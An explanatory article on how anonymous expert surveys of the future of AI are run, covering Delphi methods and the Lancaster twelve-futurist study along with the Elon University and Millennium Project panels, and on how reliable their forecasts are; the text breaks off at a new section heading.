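# Anonymous surveys of futurists and other experts about the future of AI: who is asked and how reliable the answers are

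## What is an anonymous expert survey, and who counts as a futurist?

In an anonymous expert survey, a research team picks people it regards as knowledgeable, asks them about the future and publishes a summary without their names. Headlines about what futurists expect AI to do by 2040 usually report the results of such a survey. The twelve "expert futurists" in Lancaster University's *Misinformation and irresponsible AI*, a press release from early 2024, are a typical example. The group included chief technology officers, consultants, academics and a technology journalist, but the press release doesn't name any of them.

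Such a headline may rest on careful work or on very little. To tell which, readers need to know something about how researchers collect these opinions and what a forecast must contain before anyone can judge it right or wrong.

### Surveys, canvassings and panels

The simplest method is the one-off survey. Researchers list the people they want to ask, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year, send them all the same questions and tabulate the replies. Because they know whom they invited, they can calculate what share answered and look for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

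A canvassing is a looser method in which the organisers invite many experts to give their opinions without drawing a random sample, so the percentages in the results describe only the people who answered. Rainie and Anderson (2024) gathered views this way at Elon University in North Carolina for *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*. Canvassings are good for collecting ideas and arguments but poor at showing how common a view is among experts.

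A standing panel keeps the same members for months or years and asks them new questions at intervals. The organisers can track how each member's views change and, once some of the forecast dates have passed, compare each member's answers with what happened. One-off surveys rarely allow this, because the organisers may never contact the same people again.

### How a Delphi study runs

The Lancaster researchers used a form of Delphi study, which has two or more rounds. The experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US military, tested how well groups of experts predict.

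heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early exercise in which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of RAND asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires the range narrowed to 167 to 360, but no one ever learned whether the true number lay within it.

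Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, thought that round-table discussion among experts produces compromises for bad reasons: people defer to whoever seems to have the most authority or has the loudest voice, they dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and they drift towards the majority. In a Delphi study, the experts answer questions in rounds instead of meeting. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed three features of the method: opinions reach the group without names attached, the organisers control the feedback between rounds, and the group's answer is a statistic calculated from the individual answers.

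That statistic is usually the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Unlike the average, the median can include respondents who answer "never" instead of giving a year. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, shows how much the panel disagrees.

Helmer's own illustration concerned machine intelligence and went through four rounds.

1. Each expert named the year in which a machine would become available that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The latest answers reached 2100.
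2. The organisers sent everyone the median and the interquartile range and invited them to reconsider. Anyone whose new answer lay outside the range had to give a reason.
3. The experts received the new figures with a short summary of the reasons for extreme answers, and revised again. Those still outside the range had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them.
4. The experts read these criticisms and gave a final answer. The median was 1990 and the interquartile range ran from 1985 to 2000.

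Requiring people to justify outlying answers strongly affects the results. Helmer observed that people without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their answers and defended them. This could be a sensible way to weed out guesses, but it could also wear people down. Gordon and Helmer (1964) conceded in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, the full account of the same exercise, that the feedback exerts a mild "anonymous social pressure".

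Their account also shows that the organisers changed the question along the way. The panel started with a vague item about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the answers stretched out to "never". The organisers then substituted the IQ test and later added a note on what "comprehend" meant, and the range narrowed each time. Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had brought the dates closer together, but at least some of the agreement must have come from the panel finally answering the same question.

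RAND's own researchers disagreed about whether a narrower range of answers is also more accurate. Dalkey reported that accuracy rose over the rounds wherever he could check it, while Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Participants log in to a website as often as they like during a set period, and after answering a question they see the group's current median, its interquartile range and the reasons other people have given. They can change their answers at any time. The US military research agency DARPA paid for early work on the method in 2004, hoping for faster judgments in tactical situations, and Theodore Gordon, Helmer's partner in the 1964 study, helped to develop it. It saves months compared with the 1964 study, in which Gordon and Helmer needed about two months between questionnaires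 and lost participants along the way. One drawback is that the first people to log in have almost no other answers to compare with their own, while the last see a group answer that has mostly settled.

Researchers use the name "Delphi" loosely, so a study described that way may not have four rounds or a table of quartiles. For *Interlinked Computing in 2040*, the study behind the Lancaster press release, Weir, Dyson and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts and sent them written statements for comment. The study gives no median dates.

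### Anonymous to whom?

A survey can be anonymous in two largely unrelated ways. Participants may not know which of them gave which answer (anonymity towards the panel), and the published report may not name the respondents (anonymity towards the reader).

Answers are anonymous so that panel members cannot judge an argument by the reputation of the person who made it. The drawback is that a panellist who reads that chip production will stall cannot find out whether the claim comes from a chip designer or a novelist.

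When researchers withhold respondents' names from readers, nobody outside the research team can look up the respondents' qualifications, see who employs them, or learn whether they sell advice about the risks they describe. Nor can anyone look up what they predicted ten years ago, which is probably the most useful thing to know about a forecaster.

Researchers tend to use one argument to defend both concealing who said what and concealing who took part. Weir and colleagues wrote that anonymity encourages participants to be more honest and open. This is a decent reason for concealing who said what, but a much weaker one for concealing who took part. Gordon and Helmer separated the two in 1964. Their last questionnaires let respondents tick a box if they did not mind being listed as participants, and promised that no quotation would carry anybody's name. Of the 40 respondents from outside RAND,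 31 agreed to be listed, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. The appendix also has a count of all 82 respondents by profession: 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, and so on down to five writers and one military officer. Readers can see that 42 of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, which might well lower their confidence in the panel's independence, but they cannot tell who predicted which dates.

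In fairness to small panels, colleagues will guess who said what if a report lists the names and job descriptions of twelve people and puts a quotation beside each job. With 82 people, that risk is slight.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center takes the opposite approach in its canvassing, printing some respondents' names and jobs next to their statements. For example, Stephan Adelson, the president of a consulting firm, expected that by 2040 AI's daily influence would look benign and useful to most people. Because his name is attached, anyone can ask him about that prediction in 2040. However, a consultant who signs his statement may be writing partly for future clients.

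### Who counts as a futurist

A futurist describes possible long-term futures for a living, usually as a consultant, an author or a foresight researcher inside a company or government. There is no licence or common qualification for the work. In an article republished by Stuff (2024), the lead researcher of the Lancaster study described the study's twelve futurists as people whose roles involve long-term forecasting of the effects of computer technology. That description doesn't establish whether they are good at it.

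Delphi and the futurist profession share some of their origins. Helmer wanted systematic panels to replace what he called "haphazard intuitive gambles". He co-founded the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, in 1968, according to the institute's *Our Future History*. He also acknowledged that it was far from obvious what calling somebody an expert means, and that even with reasonable criteria, the data for measuring a person's expertise may be hard to get.

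Four other groups turn up in surveys about AI, and headlines often fold them all into "experts".

AI researchers work on AI methods or publish about them. Surveys usually find them through the author lists of leading AI conferences. They know what current systems can do and why certain problems are hard, though typically only within one speciality, and their training does not cover forecasting. AGI researchers are AI researchers who work specifically towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. People seldom devote a career to something they consider impossible, so this group is to some extent self-selected for optimism that AGI is possible.

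Software engineers build or maintain software for a living. They may use AI every day without doing research on it. They know what it takes to turn a demonstration into a product that thousands of people can rely on, but they have no special insight into what laboratories will produce in ten years.

A superforecaster is a generalist whom forecasting tournament organisers have selected for high measured accuracy on earlier questions. It is the only one of the five labels that depends on a person's past accuracy. Superforecasters may know little about AI when they start.

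Some futurists are also engineers. Ray Kurzweil, for example, designed software that reads printed text aloud, later took an engineering job at Google, and became famous for his books of long-range predictions. One survey could classify him as a software engineer and another as a futurist, even if he gave both the same answers. Comparisons between engineers' and futurists' opinions therefore depend on how each research team classified people like him.

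### What makes a forecast checkable

Many AI surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can carry out every task, or in other versions most human professions, at least as well as people. Because the exact wording varies, two surveys can report different years for HLMI even if their respondents agree. For example, machines that were better than people at accountancy, translation and law but could not repair a boiler might meet the "most human professions" definition but would not meet the "every task" one.

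The form of the answer also matters. A yes-or-no prediction ("machines will reach HLMI by 2040") is easy to score, but unlike a probability ("a 60% chance by 2040"), it doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. A bare date ("2040") is the most ambiguous, because it might mean the year when the event becomes more likely than not or the year by which it is practically certain. Gordon and Helmer asked for both. The year by which their respondents felt 90% confident was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the year with even odds, so an event with even odds by 1984 would not reach 90% until about 2000.

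If the panel's median date for even odds is 2040, half the panel chose 2040 or later, and even the person in the middle sees only a 50% chance that the event will happen by then. The spread of answers can be very wide. In the 1964 study, when the median answer was 36 years ahead, the middle half of the answers typically ranged from 24 to 60 years ahead.

A forecast has resolved once its event has happened or its date has passed. If the forecast was a probability, it can then be judged more exactly than as right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

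| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25 without knowing anything, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline. Someone who always answers 90% beats it only if more than seven in ten of the events happen. Their average score is 0.09 if nine in ten happen, but 0.33, worse than the baseline, if only six in ten do. Because the errors are squared, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

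Calibration is a related test of whether, for example, about 70% of the events to which a person gave a 70% chance occur. It is not enough by itself. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Both measures also need a fair number of resolved questions, because a single event that happens after a 90% forecast is almost no evidence of skill.

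One forecast that Weir and colleagues drew from their futurists is that by 2040 "AI will be a threat to objective truth and verification". It has a year but no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. A bigger problem is that a threat can exist without the harm ever arriving, so even excellent, trusted news in 2040 would not refute the forecast. The companion claim, that people will find it "more difficult" to tell truth from fiction, has no measure of difficulty and no baseline. One interviewee said this was already happening, which makes it even harder to say what would count as a failed forecast.

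A forecaster could make the claim checkable by giving a 70% chance that, in a named annual test in 2040, most adults will fail to distinguish AI-generated news videos from genuine ones. People who disagreed about everything else could agree on the result. But this question is narrower, since a society might do badly on the test and still be able to establish what is true through trusted newspapers and courts. Gordon and Helmer faced the same difficulty in 1964. They admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, had been ambiguous, and gave as one reason that respondents would not put up with the legalistic wording that precision requires.

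## Who were the twelve futurists asked about computing in 2040?

In the Lancaster study, Weir and colleagues described only five of their twelve "expert futurists" as futurists, and listed none as an AI researcher. They originally set out to study interlinked computing rather than AI. Interlinked computer systems belong to different organisations but work together, as in a smart electricity grid. The researchers wanted to know which technologies organisations would adopt by 2040, what problems would follow, who would be responsible and what anyone could do about them.

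### From interviews to five forecasts

The team tested its questions on two people from similar fields, revised them, and then interviewed nine experts for about an hour each. Interviewers asked open-ended questions about which technologies seemed likely to have the biggest effect, how they might work together, what could go wrong between linked systems, and where solutions might come from.

Two researchers then separately coded every transcript, labelling passages by theme. They met to compare their labels, and the team wrote up the results as 36 statements. The team posted these online in July 2023 as *Interlinked Computing*, describing them as "possible forecasts" on which it wanted comments.

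For the second round, the researchers sent the statements to the nine experts as a questionnaire. Six replied in writing, and the researchers interviewed the other three again after technical trouble with the questionnaire. Three more people had by then expressed interest in taking part. The researchers interviewed two of them, and the third filled in the questionnaire, which brought the panel to twelve.

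So a quarter of the panel joined when there was already a list of forecasts to react to. The newcomers' remarks are still prominent in the published article. The first quotation under the AI safety forecast is one newcomer's comment about nations turning code into a weapon, and the only quotation under the quantum computing forecast is another's comparison with failed computer designs of the past.

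The voting stopped there, so unlike Helmer's panellists, these experts could not revise their votes after learning how the others had voted. The researchers then picked five forecasts that they thought would interest people who build or use digital technology. They can't have chosen the five for their popularity with the panel, since one had more opponents than supporters.

### Who was on the panel

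| Description in the study | Number | Joined in |
|---|---|---|
| Futurist or futurist consultant | 5 | Round one |
| Chief technology officer of a software company | 2 | One in each round |
| Chief executive of a technology start-up | 1 | Round two |
| Researcher into the future of smart grids | 1 | Round one |
| Smart-building specialist | 1 | Round one |
| Journalist specialising in smartphones | 1 | Round one |
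| University professor and public strategist | 1 | Round two |

Of the five futurists, one specialised in marketing, one in brands and retail, and one in financial retail; the other two had no stated speciality. Everyone on the panel except the smart-grid researcher and the smart-building specialist had worked in research or industry for at least 30 years. The two chief technology officers may know a good deal about AI, but their one-line descriptions don't include enough detail to tell.

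The mix of experts was sensible for the original subject. Someone who studies smart grids, for example, has had to think about what happens when many owners share one system. But the interviews coincided with a wave of media interest in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video), and every interviewee discussed AI as the leading concern. Weir and colleagues called the AI safety forecast unsurprising given the media coverage. This makes it hard to tell how much of the forecast came from the panel's expertise and how much from news coverage.

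The researchers found their experts by snowball sampling, starting with futurists whom the lead author, Charles Weir, knew personally. Parker, Scott and Geddes (2019) explain in *Snowball Sampling* that the first contacts, or "seeds", suggest other people, who suggest others in turn, until the researchers have enough participants or stop learning anything new. Because the seeds are people the researcher already knows, the sample can be skewed from the start. Seeds also tend to suggest people they expect to cooperate.

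Parker ran into one of these limits when she interviewed people who had moved to Britain from the island of St Helena, because she could reach only those who had kept in touch with other islanders. A chain of referrals among futurists could similarly miss forecasters whose colleagues consider them cranks, or AI researchers who never attend the same events.

Snowballing makes most sense when the people a researcher needs are hard to find or wary of strangers, but consultant futurists usually advertise. *Methodological Review on Delphi Technique*, a review of Delphi panels on rare diseases, cites literature that recommends purposive sampling instead when a panel needs a mix of professions. This means researchers decide beforehand which kinds of expertise they want and look for people who have them. A team that planned a panel around AI would presumably have started with someone who works on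 AI. Snowballing does help with recruiting busy executives, who are more likely to give an hour to a friend of a friend. Even with personal introductions, the Lancaster team needed several months to recruit its panel.

### What the panel agreed on

Weir and colleagues reported support for each forecast as a share of the experts who expressed an opinion, for example 5 out of 7. The table below also counts the experts who had no opinion or weren't sure.

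| Forecast for 2040 | Agreed | Disagreed | No opinion or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition will have led to corners being cut in developing safe AI | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantum computing will have limited impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| People will own public web assets and trade them as digital tokens | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-generated content will make truth harder to tell from fiction | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| It will be harder to tell accidents from criminal incidents | 5 | 2 | 5 |

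Five out of seven endorsed the last forecast, which is a majority of those counted but fewer than half of the twelve futurists. According to Weir and colleagues, those who disagreed with the quantum computing forecast either expected the technology to arrive sooner or expected little use of it. Some of the four opponents may therefore have thought the forecast too pessimistic and others too optimistic, but a simple count groups them together.

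The AI safety forecast is the only one that all twelve experts supported. As first stated, it was that competition between states and between technology companies would lead to corners being cut. In their closing summary, the researchers attached the same 12 out of 12 to a much stronger claim, that cutting corners "will have led to major disasters". Their table of votes has no row for major disasters in general. It does have one for a disaster that kills a million people, and the experts disagreed on that. Someone can believe that companies will skimp on safety without believing that disasters will follow, so the article doesn't establish that the panel was unanimous about disasters.

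The forecast about tokens will probably be the easiest to judge in 2040, because analysts can count trades. They would still need to agree on how much trading counts as "widely", the word in the closing summary, and whether shares in companies, which the article gives as an example, are "public web assets". The quantum forecast could also be judged if somebody first chose a measure of impact, such as the number of firms that use quantum computers for paid work.

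Checking the accident forecast requires a baseline that nobody on the project collected. If investigators had recorded in 2023 what share of large computer failures they could confidently classify as accidents or attacks, someone could repeat the exercise in 2040. The corner-cutting forecast is harder to check, since people will always be able to find a company that could have tested its product for longer. The forecast about truth and fiction has the problems with vague wording described earlier.

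### Two experts and a million deaths

Two of the futurists, one with no stated speciality and the other a consultant on financial retail, thought it reasonable to expect an incident around 2040 in which irresponsibly deployed AI systems cause a million deaths. Other experts disagreed, though several suggested that there could be many smaller incidents, each killing perhaps ten thousand people.

Two out of twelve is about 17%, but the share of all futurists who expect such a catastrophe could be much lower or higher. Even if the panel were a random sample and all twelve had considered the question, the 95% confidence interval for that share, calculated by the Wilson method, would run from roughly 5% to 45%.

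The range is so wide because small samples vary a lot by chance. Two votes out of twelve could reflect a fringe opinion or one that nearly half the profession holds. If 45% of futurists held the view, a random dozen would still include two or fewer who held it about one time in 25. If only 5% held it, a random dozen would include two or more who did about one time in eight.

The unanimous answer on corner-cutting is more informative, but it still leaves room for disagreement. On the same assumptions, 12 out of 12 gives an interval of about 76% to 100% for the share of futurists who agree, so as many as a quarter might reject the forecast.

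These intervals account only for the chance error in random sampling. This panel grew out of one man's contacts instead, and no formula can correct for that when nobody knows how likely any given futurist was to be invited. Even a survey of every futurist would measure only how many hold an opinion, so if 17% of them expected a million deaths, that wouldn't make the chance of a million deaths 17%.

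### How the forecasts reached the public

Lancaster University was fairly careful in its press release. It kept the original wording of the five forecasts almost intact and added that other experts disagreed about deadly incidents. It also wrote that "several" experts thought poorly implemented AI could lead to incidents with many deaths. This is defensible, but it groups the two experts who spoke of a million deaths with those who had much smaller incidents in mind.

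The release was less clear about how much the experts agreed. It introduced all five forecasts with "The experts forecast that" and gave no vote counts, so the quantum forecast, which three of the twelve experts supported, looked as well supported as the unanimous one. It also reported that most of the experts had dismissed blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, as a source of major change. In the journal article, however, several interviewees mentioned blockchain, and most of that smaller group dismissed it.

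The researchers described the study more loosely in their own article for the news site The Conversation, *The top risks from technology that we'll be facing* (2024). They called all twelve participants futurists, gave no vote counts and didn't mention any dissent. They also stated some of the forecasts more strongly, and part of that change had already happened within the journal article.

| Subject | Forecast in the journal article | Closing summary of the journal article | Article for The Conversation |
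|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Corners will be cut | Cutting corners "will have led to major disasters" | Competition and complexity "could lead to disasters" |
| Truth and fiction | "more difficult to distinguish" | "difficult to distinguish" | Generative AI "may make truth impossible to determine" |
| Accidents and attacks | "less ability to distinguish" | Organisations will be "unable to distinguish" | Sabotage will be "impossible to distinguish from normal problems" |
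| Quantum computing | "limited impact" | "only be starting to have an impact" | "may have little impact" |

The AI safety claim became milder again for the general public, since "could" replaced "will have". The other two risks changed from something being harder to its being impossible. Society can put more effort into something that is harder, but readers who are told it is impossible may reasonably conclude that nobody should try.

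The researchers also added scenarios to the Conversation article to make the risks vivid. In one, an unnoticed software error makes large numbers of cars behave erratically on the same date and kills many people around the world. This illustrates well how a shared flaw can spread, but it is the researchers' own example, and the journal article doesn't attribute it to anyone on the panel.

News sites passed this material on with little change. Stuff republished the piece in South Africa, including the part about erratic cars. Pulse Kenya ran it as *3 top risks from technology we will be facing by 2040*, with "Study" at the end of the headline. iHLS summarized the press release in *Technology in 2040*, which it subtitled "What Do Experts Think?", though the views were those of twelve people, five of them futurists.

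### What a panel of twelve can do

In their abstract, Weir and colleagues asked what the risks of linked systems are and how people might begin to address them. Measuring opinion was not the main purpose. A small, varied panel can be good at identifying risks, because a risk belongs on the list if even one person describes it convincingly.

The accident forecast, the only one of the five that is mainly about interlinked systems, is the clearest example. One chief technology officer explained that when a failure crosses company boundaries, the cause is harder to trace because companies share information less openly than departments of one firm would. The smart-grid researcher added that root-cause investigation is still immature in critical infrastructure. Both were describing problems close to their own work, and their explanation would be useful even if the other ten had disagreed.

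Researchers who use interviews this way often judge the size of their sample by saturation, which *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* defines as the point at which new data add little or nothing. Some researchers cited in *Saturation in qualitative research* suggest 12 to 15 participants, especially if the participants are fairly alike. The Lancaster panel was varied, and the 36 statements came from only nine interviews. Weir and colleagues don't report whether the ninth interview still produced new forecasts, so more interviews may well have produced others.

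Guides to Delphi studies give different minimum panel sizes. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* lists several recommendations, including ten to forty people, which covers this panel, and eight to fifteen for panels whose members have similar backgrounds. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021), which the Lancaster team cites for its method, recommends larger panels for broad subjects and at least 15 to 20 participants for statistical purposes. By that standard, twelve people can supply ideas, but the researchers shouldn't have given the vote counts so much weight.

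The panel had fewer ideas about solutions than about problems. Weir and colleagues wondered whether this was because a futurist's main job is to forecast the future rather than change it. They ended up with six recommendations. Four came from the experts:

- AI safety laws together with safety rules for government purchases of AI (11 of the 12 who had a view agreed)
- more use of social science expertise (11 of 11)
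- degree courses that combine technical subjects with legislation (10 of 10)
- "ambient accountability", or building safety audits and checks on results into the software itself (5 of 7)

The researchers drew the other two from the forecasts: investing in responsible ways to develop and deploy AI, and supporting a healthy supply of fact-checked news.

Almost all the experts supported legislation, but some doubted that it would achieve much, because countries have different interests and powerful technology companies may bend the rules in their own favour. Self-checking software also met with open scepticism, and one of the chief technology officers said that the horse had "truly bolted". Yet the researchers presented such software as the first solution in their article for The Conversation, where they called it "software jujitsu" and left out the doubts.

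The journal article ends by claiming that acting on all six points is likely to bring strong benefits. The interviews can't support this, since agreement that a law is a good idea isn't evidence that it would work. The researchers cite a favourable review of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 computing predictions as evidence that forecasting works, but Kahn and Wiener used other methods.

The article has no section on limitations, although it discusses why the experts disagreed. It also discloses that its funding came through GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and that the funding terms required a review of the text for official secrets. Nothing in the five forecasts suggests that the funding or the review influenced them.

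### The follow-up with 22 specialists

Weir's next study, *The Human Factor* (2025), was better documented. Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues approached 40 people and recruited 22 to answer questions about software risks to Britain's critical infrastructure, such as energy, health and communications. Each had to have at least five years' expertise in an infrastructure field and be currently involved, professionally, in both cybersecurity and thinking about the future.

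The researchers again relied on referrals, but this time they reported how many participants came from each source. Their colleagues suggested ten, other participants suggested seven, and the researchers approached five directly. They acknowledged two limitations that also apply to the earlier study. Referrals would bias the results if too many participants belonged to the same professional community, and condensing about 200,000 words of interviews into a 2,000-word report might have lost important themes.

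The second study also reports more of the disagreement. In it, 12 participants strongly agreed that small faults will sometimes spread through connected systems and affect vital services, 6 somewhat agreed and 2 somewhat disagreed. The researchers published participants' objections next to these figures, including that such failures already happen and might not get worse by 2040.

The researchers had expected AI to dominate the results again, but it didn't. Nearly everyone discussed it, but the only specifically AI-based risk left after the participants chose their top five was AI-assisted phishing, the use of AI to trick people into revealing confidential information or installing malicious software, and it was not among the most pressing. The greatest concern was that people would respond badly to accidents and attacks, for example because they were poorly trained or failed to share information.

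This doesn't refute the earlier panel, because the second group was asked a narrower question and its members seemed to assume that new research and regulation would deal with most AI threats. Weir and colleagues also wrote that they had avoided prompting people with the earlier forecasts, yet one question in their interview script includes some of those forecasts, two of them about AI. If anything, that should have pushed AI up the list. But since both the panel and the question had changed, there is no way to tell which change moved it down.

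## Who sits on the larger panels of futurists and technology experts?

The larger panels have hundreds of members, which removes most of the chance error seen in the Lancaster study. A random sample of 979 experts that split 63% to 37% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But like the Lancaster panel, these panels aren't random samples, and the one person in ten who replies to an invitation may differ from experts in general.

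### Elon University's canvassings

Elon University has run the longest series of these surveys. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, count 49 reports that the university produced with the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, between 2004 and 2023. Elon now runs the series alone, and the 2026 report is the 52nd. One report from 2014 was about jobs in 2025, so its forecasts can now be checked.

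In the summer of 2018, Elon University and Pew sent an opt-in invitation to more than 10,000 people, asking whether AI would leave most people better off in 2030 than in 2018. According to Elon's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018), 979 people answered, fewer than one in ten of those invited. Of these, 63% expected most people to be better off and 37% did not, while 25 picked neither option.

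The question offered only two futures, one in which AI enhances people's abilities and most are better off, and one in which it reduces human autonomy so much that most are not. Respondents who expected AI to make little difference had no obvious answer. One of them, a "distinguished professor of information science", expected minimal impact for most people and so chose "not better off". The 37% who chose that answer therefore did not all expect AI to do harm.

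Respondents could sign their answers or stay anonymous, and Elon University published the two sets separately. Some anonymous respondents have a useful description, such as a professor of AI at an Italian university. Others are just "a chief marketing officer" or "an anonymous respondent". A principal architect at "a major global technology company" thought AI was a precondition for a world without scarcity, while a principal architect at "a top-five technology company" thought it would let vicious regimes track their citizens at all times. Readers can't tell which of the two knows more about AI, or whether they work for the same company.

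For a later wave in October 2023, reported in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) invited 2,000 people to answer questions about life in 2040. Some of the people on the mailing list had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995, and Elon found them for a study in 2003. Others came from earlier canvassings. The organisers added more than 1,000 new names that autumn from universities, companies, governments, think tanks and bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. A list built this way will include many people who know how the internet developed, which is different from knowing how AI will develop.

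A journalist could quote any of four numbers as the size of the panel. In all, 328 people answered at least one question, 251 took the multiple-choice questions, 231 answered the questions on artificial general intelligence and 166 wrote an answer to the open question.

Among respondents who named their main field, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 14% futurists or consultants, and 9% technology developers or administrators. Advocates and activist users made up 8%, internet pioneers 4%, and entrepreneurs or business leaders 3%, with 11% in other fields. The number of AI researchers is unknown because they had no category of their own, and a "research scientist" could be a sociologist. Some AI researchers certainly took part, including Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist who co-directed Stanford University's AI Index. The number of futurists is also unknown because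 they share a category with consultants.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that 45% of the panel thought a scientific consensus that AGI had been achieved was likely by 2040, and 49% thought it unlikely. This is one of the few questions in the series with a date, but the outcome depends on agreement among scientists, who might still be arguing over the definition years after such a system was in use. Panelists also rated how likely it was that AGI "could pose" an existential risk at some point, probably after 2040. Someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster could reasonably answer "very likely", since even a small chance is a risk.

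For the same project, the market research company Ipsos polled 1,021 Americans from a panel it had recruited by picking phone numbers and addresses at random. Experts can't be randomly sampled like this because there is no complete list of people who understand AI's effects on society. The public was more pessimistic than the experts about work, with 55% expecting AI's effect on employment opportunities by 2040 to be more negative than positive, compared with 43% of the canvassed experts. The comparison is only rough, because the public could answer "not sure" and the experts couldn't. The expert figures also need some care, since the percentages for the criminal justice system add up to 128, apparently because two of them were copied from the row on politics.

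### The 2025 and 2026 waves

At the end of 2024, the Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 2,000 people to answer questions for *Being Human in 2035*, and 301 did. It asked whether AI would change "the essence of being human" over the next decade. Half of the respondents expected changes about equally for better and worse, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better. Most respondents (61%) thought the change would be considerable or dramatic.

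The Imagining the Digital Future Center ran its latest wave from December 2025 to February 2026. It had doubled its mailing list to more than 4,000 people in the previous six months, but only 386 answered. The center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* shows how broad the panel was. The writers in its opening chapter include a documentary filmmaker, a pastoral counsellor, several futurists, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal. Such a mixed group is better suited to questions about how people will cope with AI than to questions about when a particular capability will arrive.

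In this wave, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, which is a safe prediction. The report's main claim was more ambitious, that the "vast majority" of respondents wanted a coordinated "resilience infrastructure" for the AI age. None of the published multiple-choice results covers this. The claim rests on written answers from about 250 of the 386 respondents (65%), some of whom wrote only a sentence or so. The essay prompt also included the question of what actions "must we take right now to reinforce human and systems resilience", so it's not surprising that the writers proposed some.

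The executive summary also gets a date wrong. Anderson and Rainie write there that 13% of the experts thought this level of change was 20 to 30 years away, but those experts chose the option "in the next 10 to 20 years". A reporter relying on the summary would put this group's forecast a decade too late.

The organisers asked respondents whether they had used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to help write their answers. Of the 197 who replied, 19% said they had used one somewhat and 7% said one had made a significant difference. The organisers also used language models to help find themes in the essays. Neither practice invalidates the results, but if about a quarter of the essayists used similar models, some of the agreement between essays may have come from the models.

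### The Millennium Project's 55 leaders and 335 participants

The Millennium Project is an international network of futurists with more than 70 local groups, called Nodes. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes three phases of its recent work on AGI governance: collecting the views of 55 "AGI leaders" from the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia; having a larger panel assess possible rules; and writing scenarios.

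The Millennium Project interviewed only about 25 of the 55 leaders and "documented" another 30, according to its *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), a set of slides for a planning meeting in Dubai. Jerome Glenn, who runs the project, described the material as personal interviews and statements. *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023) notes that the experts could also choose which of the 22 questions to address. The number of people behind any one answer may therefore be well below 55. This matters little for collecting issues, which was the aim here, but it would matter a great deal if someone reported that "most of 55 AGI leaders" believed something.

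The Millennium Project surveyed the larger panel in a real-time Delphi from 15 November to 31 December 2023. It reasoned that trusted global rules for AGI would need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts, so it recruited a much broader group through its Nodes and other contacts (Millennium Project, 2024). Glenn also posted an invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

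The project's website lists 335 panelists from 65 countries. The draft report on the same exercise counts 338 people who signed in, of whom 229 gave at least one answer. Glenn's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page also gives 229. So about a third of those who signed in appear to have answered nothing, though they may have read what others wrote. Those who did answer could skip any question they didn't feel comfortable with.

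Glenn handled anonymity much as Gordon and Helmer had in 1964. He promised not to connect any answer with a name and to list all participants in the report unless they asked him not to.

The participants assessed five models of global governance and about 40 possible regulations, or 41 according to the Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026). *Future AI* lists the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, as funders of the interviews. The questions took the arrival of AGI as their starting point, so the answers don't show how likely the panel thought it was. The project's scenarios are dated 2035, but five individual authors, including Glenn, wrote them. They illustrate a range of outcomes from failure to success and are not predictions by the 335 experts.

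### A Delphi study of 272 AI risk specialists

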